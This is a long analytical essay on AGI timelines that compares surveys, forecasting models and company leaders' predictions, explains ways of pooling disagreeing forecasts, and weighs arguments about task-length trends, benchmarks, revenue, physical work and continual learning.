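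Two of the forecasters gave no date for a 90% chance of AGI because they doubted the chance would ever get that high. They thought some other catastrophe might permanently stop progress first, not that AGI was technically impossible. Part of the probability they gave to AGI arriving late or never is therefore the probability of a disaster, so not all of it is good news.

### AI-safety leaders in February 2026

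The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). Before the 2026 meeting, its organisers surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. As in the AI Impacts surveys, they asked when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. But the threshold is lower than "every task", because there could still be a few occupations that AI can't automate.

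The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight people answered the question about when the chance would reach 25%, and their median answer was 2030.

The top of that range is 2036 because about three quarters of respondents had a median date of 2036 or earlier. This is different from a 75% chance of AGI by 2036, because each person's forecast extends many years past its median. Most respondents published no figure for 2036 itself.

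In the survey, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2035, so each of them must put the chance that it arrives after 2036 at 50% or less. The two medians, a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033, together approximate a typical respondent's forecast. They imply a 12.6% chance each year between 2030 and 2033 that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. If that yearly chance stays the same after 2033, the chance of AGI arriving after 2036 is about 33%. If it halves, the chance is 41%.

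Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work done on computers. The chance that AGI limited to computer work will take more than ten years would be lower, perhaps around 30%.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of views, asked them to read memos promoting those views, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the effect was real but thought the critic had exaggerated it, and replied that it was fair for an event about existential risk to select people who worry about it. The organiser added that attendees' votes had soon decided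 which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading the memos.

That argument was mainly about which risks deserve more money, and the memos probably didn't change anyone's AGI forecasts much. Another critic raised a more relevant problem. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to make AI safety their career, and those who worry mostly about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't go to such a meeting. The survey is good evidence of what people committed to this work believe, but someone using it to estimate when AGI will arrive should probably put the chance that it takes more than ten years somewhat above 33–41%.

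### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a published model to forecast several milestones. The first is an automated coder, which the project counts as achieved when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A later milestone is AGI, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

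The original model started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI systems can complete reliably enough, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A forecaster must then decide how quickly this length is doubling and how long it has to get before companies could do without human engineers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of four months and a required length of one year at an 80% success rate.

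If the best systems could do two-hour tasks at that reliability, the length would have to double ten times to reach a working year, which is about 2,000 hours, or roughly a thousand times as long. At four months per doubling, that takes 40 months. This result is far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the task length required. Kokotajlo had previously required tasks of three years, which would add only about six months, while a doubling time of eight months would add 40.

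The full model uses the task lengths to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, instead of simply extending the line. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. The model then projects that effective compute will grow faster as AI takes over more of the research, at a rate that also depends on the supply of chips and researchers.

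In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, because estimating from task lengths has serious problems. Nobody knows what length is enough, or whether any length would be, and people disagree strongly about whether the doubling of task lengths will speed up. One new method uses the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses how much AI speeds up human programmers.

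Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The model extrapolates the speedup minus one, so that no speedup counts as zero. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. Kokotajlo estimates five months per doubling, or about 21 months in total, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

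The starting point, today's speedup from AI, is quite uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, but people are often bad at judging their own speedup. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Even starting from 1.04, with the other numbers unchanged, the automated coder would arrive only two years later, in spring 2030, if the doubling continues.

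Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and one of them, Lifland, had seen the simple speedup model's results before he set his own inputs for it.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, puts the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The model's output was 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought was overconfident. His figures imply at most a 20% chance that the automated coder comes after 2036, or about 15% if the yearly chance of its arriving, given that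 it hasn't already, stays the same as between his two dates. His chance that AGI comes after 2036 must be higher, since the coder comes first.

The most useful figure for AGI itself comes from Kokotajlo's published distribution, from which Toby Ord reads a 24% chance that AGI arrives after January 2037. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2050. His January 2026 forecast for superintelligence gave a 10% chance of a date after 2195.

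Ord seems to have used a distribution from before the April update, which moved both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI dates about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's credence today is therefore probably a little below 24%. But a person making plans has a reason to adjust the figure upward, because the project has stated since August that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If someone accepts the 24% but also sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push AGI past 2036, their overall figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.24, or 39%.

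Some specialists in AI risk expect AGI later. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the speed of scientific progress. He gives it only about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years. He must therefore put the chance that it is more than ten years away at a bit above 50%, more than twice Kokotajlo's figure.

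Small differences between specialists' forecasts mean much less. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed their own forecasts between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but withdrew this after checking the numbers and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

### What AI companies' leaders have forecast

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government in its recommendations for a national AI plan that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast and reports that no other AI company is known to have an official one. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

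Anthropic sets a high threshold for powerful AI. The system has to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, do anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and work alone on tasks for days or weeks. The computing resources used to train it could run millions of copies, each much faster than a person. It could direct people or machines that do physical work, but it does not have to do that work itself.

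The document gives no probability, and Anthropic's other statements vary between "we expect" and weaker words such as "could". Redwood Research assumes the company meant about 50%. Either way, a predicted date of early 2027 gives almost no information about the chance that AGI takes more than ten years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came closer to stating that chance in February 2025, when he wrote that such systems would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, he gave at most a 5% chance to a date after 2036. That is by far the lowest figure from any of these forecasters, and it leaves little probability for long delays from unexpected technical obstacles, a war or a pause in development.

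Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends showed. It proposed counting the prediction as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most office jobs that people can do remotely. One such failure would not prove much, since events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. In late 2025, Redwood Research thought AI this capable would more likely than not arrive within ten years, so it disagrees with Anthropic a great deal about 2027 but less about 2036.

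Other leaders' statements are harder to use. According to 80,000 Hours, the heads of AI companies were generally predicting AGI in two to five years at the start of 2025, without clearly defining the term. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. This is a company's goal for one kind of work, so it doesn't imply any particular probability that AGI is more than ten years away.

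These leaders have reasons to give early dates. A company that seems close to AGI can raise money and recruit staff more easily, and a government that thinks AGI is about to arrive may take the company's recommendations more seriously. People who thought AGI was fifty years away would also have been unlikely to start a company to build it, so the leaders' dates would probably be too early on average even if they were all sincere.

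Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, such as how well the next generation of models is doing. 80,000 Hours thinks they have been among the most accurate forecasters of recent progress, although too optimistic. It expects AGI to come later than they predict, but perhaps only a few years later. Adding a few years to their dates of 2027 to 2030 still gives a date before 2036.

Their more specific predictions have been mixed. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code by that September. Redwood Research believes this did not happen on time, though the share of code that AI writes is hard to measure and is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done.

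AI Futures Project gives some weight, but not much, to what researchers inside the companies expect. Some researchers its forecasters respect expect AI to automate AI research even sooner than the project does, and they say so in private as well as in public, where the incentive to impress investors is presumably stronger. The project argues that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to think there won't be one, so the fact that some do expect it must be at least weak evidence that there will be.

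## How to combine forecasts that disagree, and how far to trust them

Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 24% chance that AGI is more than ten years away, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives perhaps 85%. Anyone making plans has to combine forecasts like these into a single probability, or at least a range, and then decide how much to rely on it.

### Two kinds of spread

The middle half of the AI-safety leaders' median dates ran from 2031 to 2036. This range shows how much the leaders disagree with each other, but each leader's own uncertainty about the date may be much larger.

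The gap between forecasters' medians doesn't measure how uncertain each forecaster is. Three forecasters could have medians of 2033, 2034 and 2035 while each gives a 25% chance to AGI arriving after 2050 or never. If the yearly chance of arrival stays steady after each median, all three give between 44% and 48% to AGI being more than ten years away. Another group could disagree far more, with medians of 2029, 2040 and 2060, while each member is certain of the date to within a year or two.

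The law of total variance separates the two kinds of spread. If someone picks a forecaster at random, and then picks a date at random from that forecaster's distribution, the variance of the date is

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

If two forecasters' distributions centre on 2035 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of ten years, an equal-weight average of the distributions has a variance of 125. Of that, 100 (80%) comes from the forecasters' individual uncertainty and only 25 (20%) from their disagreement.

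*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* applies this formula to the panel's first three waves. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. One question asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and a typical expert's own middle range ran from 9% to 28%. Combining the disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty gives a wider range, from about 7% to 35%.

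These waves did not include a question about the date of AGI, so the split for that question could be quite different. The formula also fails for a forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive, because that forecaster has no average date, but quartiles still work. The panel's later quartiles for AGI (2039, 2050 and 2065, if it arrives this century) appear to be medians of the experts' own quartiles, so the 26 years between the outer two roughly measure a typical expert's uncertainty. The range of opinion across the whole panel is probably wider.

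### Three ways to pool

Suppose three people put the chance that AGI is more than ten years away at 20%, 50% and 95%. There are three common ways to pool these estimates into one probability.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (20% + 50% + 95%) / 3 | 55% |
| Median | The middle answer | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of 0.25 × 1 × 19, which is 1.68 | 63% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p / (1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 95% becomes 19. The pooled odds of 1.68 convert back to a probability of 1.68 / (1 + 1.68), or about 63%.

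The mean is the right choice when you think exactly one of the forecasters is right but have no idea which. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean, and in one of its examples two experts give a claim probabilities of 10% and 1%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the claim's probability is the mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, which is too low on that assumption.

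The median suits a large group in which some people may have misread the question or answered carelessly, because it doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. If the person at 95% changed to 55%, the median would still be 50%. This is a drawback if that person knows something the others don't.

The geometric mean of odds gives more weight to people who are nearly certain. If the person at 95% moved to 99.9%, the arithmetic mean would rise by less than two points, but the geometric mean of odds would go from 63% to 86%. This is reasonable if the person has strong evidence, and harmful if they are overconfident. Someone who answered 100% would force the pooled result to 100%, whatever the others thought.

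Its main theoretical advantage is that you get the same answer whether you update the forecasts on news before or after combining them. Suppose a new result leads all three people to halve their odds that AGI is more than ten years away. Pooling their new forecasts gives about 46%, and so does halving the odds of the old pooled forecast. With the mean, averaging the new forecasts gives 45%, but halving the odds of the old average gives 38%.

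The geometric method also has a slightly better record. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. It beat them slightly on about 850 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On the Metaculus questions, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved accuracy more than switching between the three methods did. The advantage may not carry over to forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because all of these questions had known answers and that one does not.

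For AGI, choosing whose forecasts to include usually matters more than choosing a formula to combine them. Dropping the person at 95% from the example cuts the mean from 55% to 35% and the geometric mean of odds from the equivalent of 63% to 33%. David Atkinson pooled a set of older AGI forecasts using the geometric mean of odds and got a median of 2043, with results close to those from another method.

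Forecasts with different thresholds for AGI shouldn't go into the same pool. One person could, without contradiction, give a 30% chance that AI is more than ten years away from doing most remote work and an 85% chance that it is more than ten years away from doing every task, including physical ones. The average, about 58%, isn't the probability of either event. It's better to pool the forecasts for each threshold separately and use the result for the threshold that matters to the decision.

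Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. Kokotajlo's 24% and the expert panel's 85%, for example, both refer to AI that outperforms very capable people at non-physical work, with thresholds close enough for a rough comparison. If we weight the two equally, their mean is about 55%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 57%. It is harder to decide whether they deserve equal weight.

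### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to decide which camp is right about AGI's date, and should spread their credence over a wide range of years. His argument in *Broad timelines* has roughly four steps:

1. Well-informed people from several fields still disagree about the date, although they all revise their views as evidence comes in.
2. When equally capable people disagree, the other person turns out to have seen things more clearly about half the time. Someone with a narrow forecast has to treat this as very unlikely.
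3. Many of the forecasters hold broad distributions themselves, including Kokotajlo, whose 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.
4. So a person who takes all of them seriously should have a broad distribution too, probably broader than any one of theirs.

Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because other people's disagreement isn't always a reason to widen a forecast. One commenter under the essay gives a 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years, and says that allowing for other experts' opinions widens the commenter's distribution only a bit. That can be reasonable if a forecaster already knows the evidence behind a rival's later date and has found a mistake in the reasoning, because the date itself then adds no information. The rival may also be brilliant in general but not good at this question.

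But people on both sides think they have found the other side's mistake, and at least one side must be wrong. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling of having found a mistake. Some forecasters may still deserve more weight than others.

The method of pooling also affects how much disagreement widens the combined forecast. Suppose two forecasters have bell-shaped distributions centred on 2032 and 2048, each with a standard deviation of eight years. Averaging their probabilities year by year gives a distribution with a standard deviation of about 11 years. Pooling them geometrically gives a bell curve centred on 2040 whose standard deviation is still eight years. Ord favours averaging, and suggests that doing this with the distributions of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach.

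*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cautions that averaging distributions may not be the most accurate method. Even if every forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, the averaged distribution may not be. Still, the geometric result in the example gives the highest probability to 2040, which neither forecaster thinks is the most likely year. The wide average better describes the beliefs of someone who suspects that one camp is simply right.

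A distribution can be broad without being late. Someone who gives a 5% chance to AGI being more than ten years away, and then puts a third of their weight on the expert panel's 85%, ends up at about 32%. Someone who starts at 90% and gives Kokotajlo's 24% the same weight ends up at 68%. Ord's argument therefore counts against any credence near 0% or 100%, but it doesn't settle whether the right figure is 35% or 65%.

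### The 2022 tournament

One way to weight forecasts is by the forecasters' track records. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, so the best available substitute is their record on nearer-term questions about AI. 80,000 Hours compared five groups of experts and concluded that none of their forecasts seem especially reliable.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AGI results with the Institute, reports the median chances they gave that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The last column of the table assumes that the chance rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2050.

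| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2036 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | About 93% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | About 84% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% | About 80% |

Only five AI experts answered, so their row shows little about AI experts in general. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

The tournament also asked for the date of "advanced AI", using a set of tests much like those in Metaculus's harder question but without the model car. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as deeply. That is lower than the chance in the table for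 2050. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since Bostrom might affirm that AGI exists well before AI can replace all human labour. The survey also had more respondents and, unlike the tournament, did not reward accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by 2025, and shows that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result AI achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, 7.2% to its result on MMLU, which covers exam questions from many subjects, and 20.1% to its result on QuALITY, a reading test. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. The average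 probability across these four outcomes was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for AI experts.

One large surprise could have caused all four misses, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the results had been independent, a well-calibrated forecaster who gave them such low chances would be extremely unlikely to see all four happen. The forecasters greatly overestimated how quickly green hydrogen would get cheaper and how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by machines, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

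Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, which is good evidence for pooling forecasts. Individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend. The Institute found no consistent link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks, including extinction.

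The AI experts were less surprised by the four AI results than the superforecasters were, so perhaps they deserve more weight. Suppose someone weights the two groups equally at first and treats the four results as a single event, to which the experts gave a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Bayes' rule then raises the experts' weight to 72%. Using the table above, the pooled chance that AGI comes after 2036 falls from about 87% to 84%. The change is small because both groups expected AGI to be fairly far off.

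### Benchmarks and the date of AGI

Forecasters had made similar mistakes before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, in which professional forecasters badly underestimated future AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They also guessed too low in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts guessed even lower.

The pattern has continued on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Institute concluded that its median expert was substantially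 underestimating progress.

One reader pointed out that this test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them, so it added only two. That makes the miss look smaller, though AI still reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 almost five years early. In another forecast, which is still open, the panel's median expert expected in spring 2026 that the longest software task AI completes 80% of the time would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

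People who follow AI closely did much better in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in their careers, who had found the survey mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
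| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

They were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the other two. These results don't show that their early dates for AGI also deserve trust, because the review found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck.

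This happens because many people who expect AGI late still expect AI to keep improving on benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, and Eli Lifland, who expects it much sooner. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much progress on benchmarks reveals about progress towards AGI. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear instructions and quick feedback. Real research involves huge amounts of existing code and many jobs going on at once, so a system could do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate real research.

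In Bayesian terms, a result changes the odds between two views only if it was more likely under one than the other. If Erdil and Lifland both expected the scores of 2025, those scores give no reason to prefer either forecaster. But someone who predicted a late date because they expected slow benchmark progress should now expect AGI sooner. The expert panel's misses are therefore a reason to lower its 85% slightly, but nobody has shown how many of its members were reasoning that way.

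Revenue may be a better sign, since customers pay for work they find useful. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, though Epoch AI estimates that even with a correct figure, optimistic respondents would have forecast only about $19 billion. Paid use of AI therefore grew faster than these forecasters expected, even though they gave very early dates for AGI. But companies can earn a great deal from AI that helps workers without replacing them, so revenue too is only indirect evidence.

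### Do forecasters react too much to news?

AGI forecasts have changed direction more than once. FutureSearch compared forecasts published from 2023 to April 2026 and found that most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei and the Metaculus crowd, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier, after rapid progress at Anthropic.

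Forecasters can reasonably change direction, because evidence can be encouraging one year and disappointing the next. But they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, and the author at FutureSearch admits to feeling that he more or less can.

The size of a forecaster's revisions gives a rough test of whether they are changing their forecast too much. If their credence is p and their revisions have no predictable direction, the squares of all their later revisions should add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the answer is known. On Metaculus's harder question, the chance of a date after 2036 fell from about 37% in June 2026 to 24% in October. Starting from 37%, the expected total is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.23, and the square of a 13-point move is 0.017, about 7% of that. One such move in four months is fine. If a move that size happened every four months, the squares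 would add up to more than 0.23 in under five years, and the question could stay open until 2036. That would suggest overreaction, though a single forecast could exceed the average by chance.

Over longer periods, forecasters seem to have reacted too slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that the typical wait for AGI forecast on Metaculus fell from 50 years to five. Forecasters who keep giving new evidence too little weight would produce a long run of revisions in the same direction, but so could a few real surprises. When the Institute asked its expert panel again, after nine months, how important AI would be in 2040, 15% of participants had raised their answer by more than one level on a ten-level scale and 11% had lowered it by more than one. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so some of those changes were probably noise.

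Forecasters react slowly over years and may overreact over months, so it's hard to justify correcting their latest forecasts in either direction. A person can still avoid plans that depend on the exact numbers. If a plan makes sense when the chance that AGI is more than ten years away is 24% but not when it is 37%, it could stop making sense after four months of ordinary revisions.

### Do people predict AGI within their own lifetimes?

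A more cynical explanation for AGI dates is that people choose them to suit themselves. The technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives, late enough to be believable but early enough for them to benefit. He called this the "Maes-Garreau law", after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true of AGI, forecasts would depend more on the forecaster's age than on the state of AI.

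In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found little support for the claim that predictions cluster just before the predictors' expected deaths. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years in the future.

Older people who habitually say "about twenty years" could easily seem to follow the Maes-Garreau law, because for a 65-year-old that date falls near the end of a normal lifespan. A 30-year-old who gives the same answer expects to live for decades afterwards. More recent forecasts fit the law even less well. Most of Epoch AI's 421 respondents were at the start of their careers and can probably expect to live past 2070, yet half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

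More worryingly, Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions contradicted one another widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from old predictions that had already failed. But the people they studied mostly named a single date and had far less evidence about AI than forecasters have now. Their study is a good reason to distrust a bare claim that AGI is twenty years away, but it can't show whether today's probability distributions are any better.

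## Arguments for and against expecting AGI later than ten years from now

Forecasters who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2060 mostly look at the same measurements of AI progress. They disagree about whether the trends will continue and how close to AGI we would get if they did.

### The trend in task lengths

The best-known argument for an early date starts from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete half the time. It has three premises:

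1. This length has grown exponentially for years.
2. It will keep growing quickly for several more years.
3. An AI system that can complete tasks lasting a working year can do most of the work that people do on computers.

If all three are true, AI that does most non-physical work will probably arrive before the end of 2036.

The evidence for the first premise is good. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts this length at about 6 hours for the best system of 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. By July, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best systems, which often completed work that takes a person 12 to 24 hours.

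The second premise could be largely wrong and AGI could still arrive within ten years. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at the current pace or four years at the older one. AI would reach year-long tasks after 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 17 months from December 2026, over four times the current figure.

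People who expect AGI much later therefore usually reject the third premise. Two of Wiblin's four reasons for caution only add some time. First, METR compares AI with people who have never seen the software before, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. Correcting for that adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the current pace. Second, employers need AI to succeed far more than half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that, among tasks of the length at which AI succeeds half the time, it always completes a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Allowing four more doublings for reliability brings the total to about 14, which would take just under five years at the current pace and a bit over eight at the older one.

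Wiblin's other two reasons matter more. METR's tasks are clearly specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and coding is only one part of AI research. Companies improve AI at such tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a computer checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The trend may be a much weaker guide to AI's progress on work that nobody can check quickly.

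### Test scores and whole jobs

AI has also improved quickly on broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 40 benchmarks (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). According to Wiblin, the index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. In August 2026, AI Futures Project put the top score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year.

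Points on the index are easier to interpret when converted into computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the score rises by about 15 points each time training compute grows tenfold (6.5 points for each factor of e). A year of progress therefore currently raises the score about as much as using ten times the compute with unchanged algorithms. Nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI.

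Models have also improved quickly on hard tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they went from random guessing in 2022 to about 90% at the end of 2024. Wiblin's evidence from 2026 includes an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which the model could not have copied from an answer key.

The main objection to expecting AGI sooner is the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work, about which forecasters such as Erdil and Lifland disagree. A computer can't easily grade how well someone decides what to build, deals with colleagues or judges whether an idea is promising, so current training methods are poorly suited to such work. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord argues that benchmarks have become less representative of other abilities since companies began to rely on reinforcement learning,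 because it improves only skills that a computer can check and that the industry cares about.

Economic evidence fits this objection fairly well. A writer on the blog Second Thoughts puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, which is extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low if AI is as capable as its scores imply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

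Activity has also risen faster than output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but technical workers whom METR surveyed reported productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A gap like this is expected when AI speeds up only part of a job. If coding takes half an engineer's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long as before, so output rises to only 1.8 times its previous level.

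But firms take time to adopt new tools, so weak economic effects don't show that AI lacks the ability. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue also grew at an annualised rate of 700% over six months, by Wiblin's calculation. Growth that fast can't continue for long. Anthropic's revenue grew even faster, and at that rate it would reach the world's current GDP in early 2028.

Experiments that give AI a whole job to do are better evidence of its ability than revenue, which also depends on employers' willingness to use it. Wiblin describes AI systems managing simulated vending machines, or a real café and shop with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that AI still struggles to run a business. These failures are probably the best current reason to expect AGI later than the task-length trend implies, though AI agents were also poor at long coding projects until late 2025.

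### Physical work, reliability and cost

A strict definition delays AGI more when its requirements are harder to meet. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all computer work by the end of 2036. If it can, they give a 50% chance that robots will also be able to do nearly all physical work by then, and if both happen, an 80% chance that the machines will cost less than people. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%. The chance that AGI is more than ten years away is therefore 30% if the definition requires only computer work, and 72% if it requires all three.

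The reply is that one success makes the next more likely. AI that could do nearly all computer work could design robots and write their software, so 50% may be too low. Someone would still have to build the factories and test the machines, and there would be little time left to do that if computer work were automated only in 2035.

Cost could be a reason to expect AGI either sooner or later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the price of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. However, Wiblin reports that the rent for an H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December and July because demand for AI had outgrown the supply of chips. The first systems that can do a job may therefore be too expensive to replace many workers, even if later ones are cheap.

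### A missing ability

Some researchers think current systems lack something that scaling them up won't provide. They most often name continual learning, which would let a system get better at a job over months of doing it, as a new employee does. If most jobs require this and nobody knows how to build it, then AGI depends on a discovery whose date forecasters can't predict from trends. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that AGI will require new ideas as well as better code.

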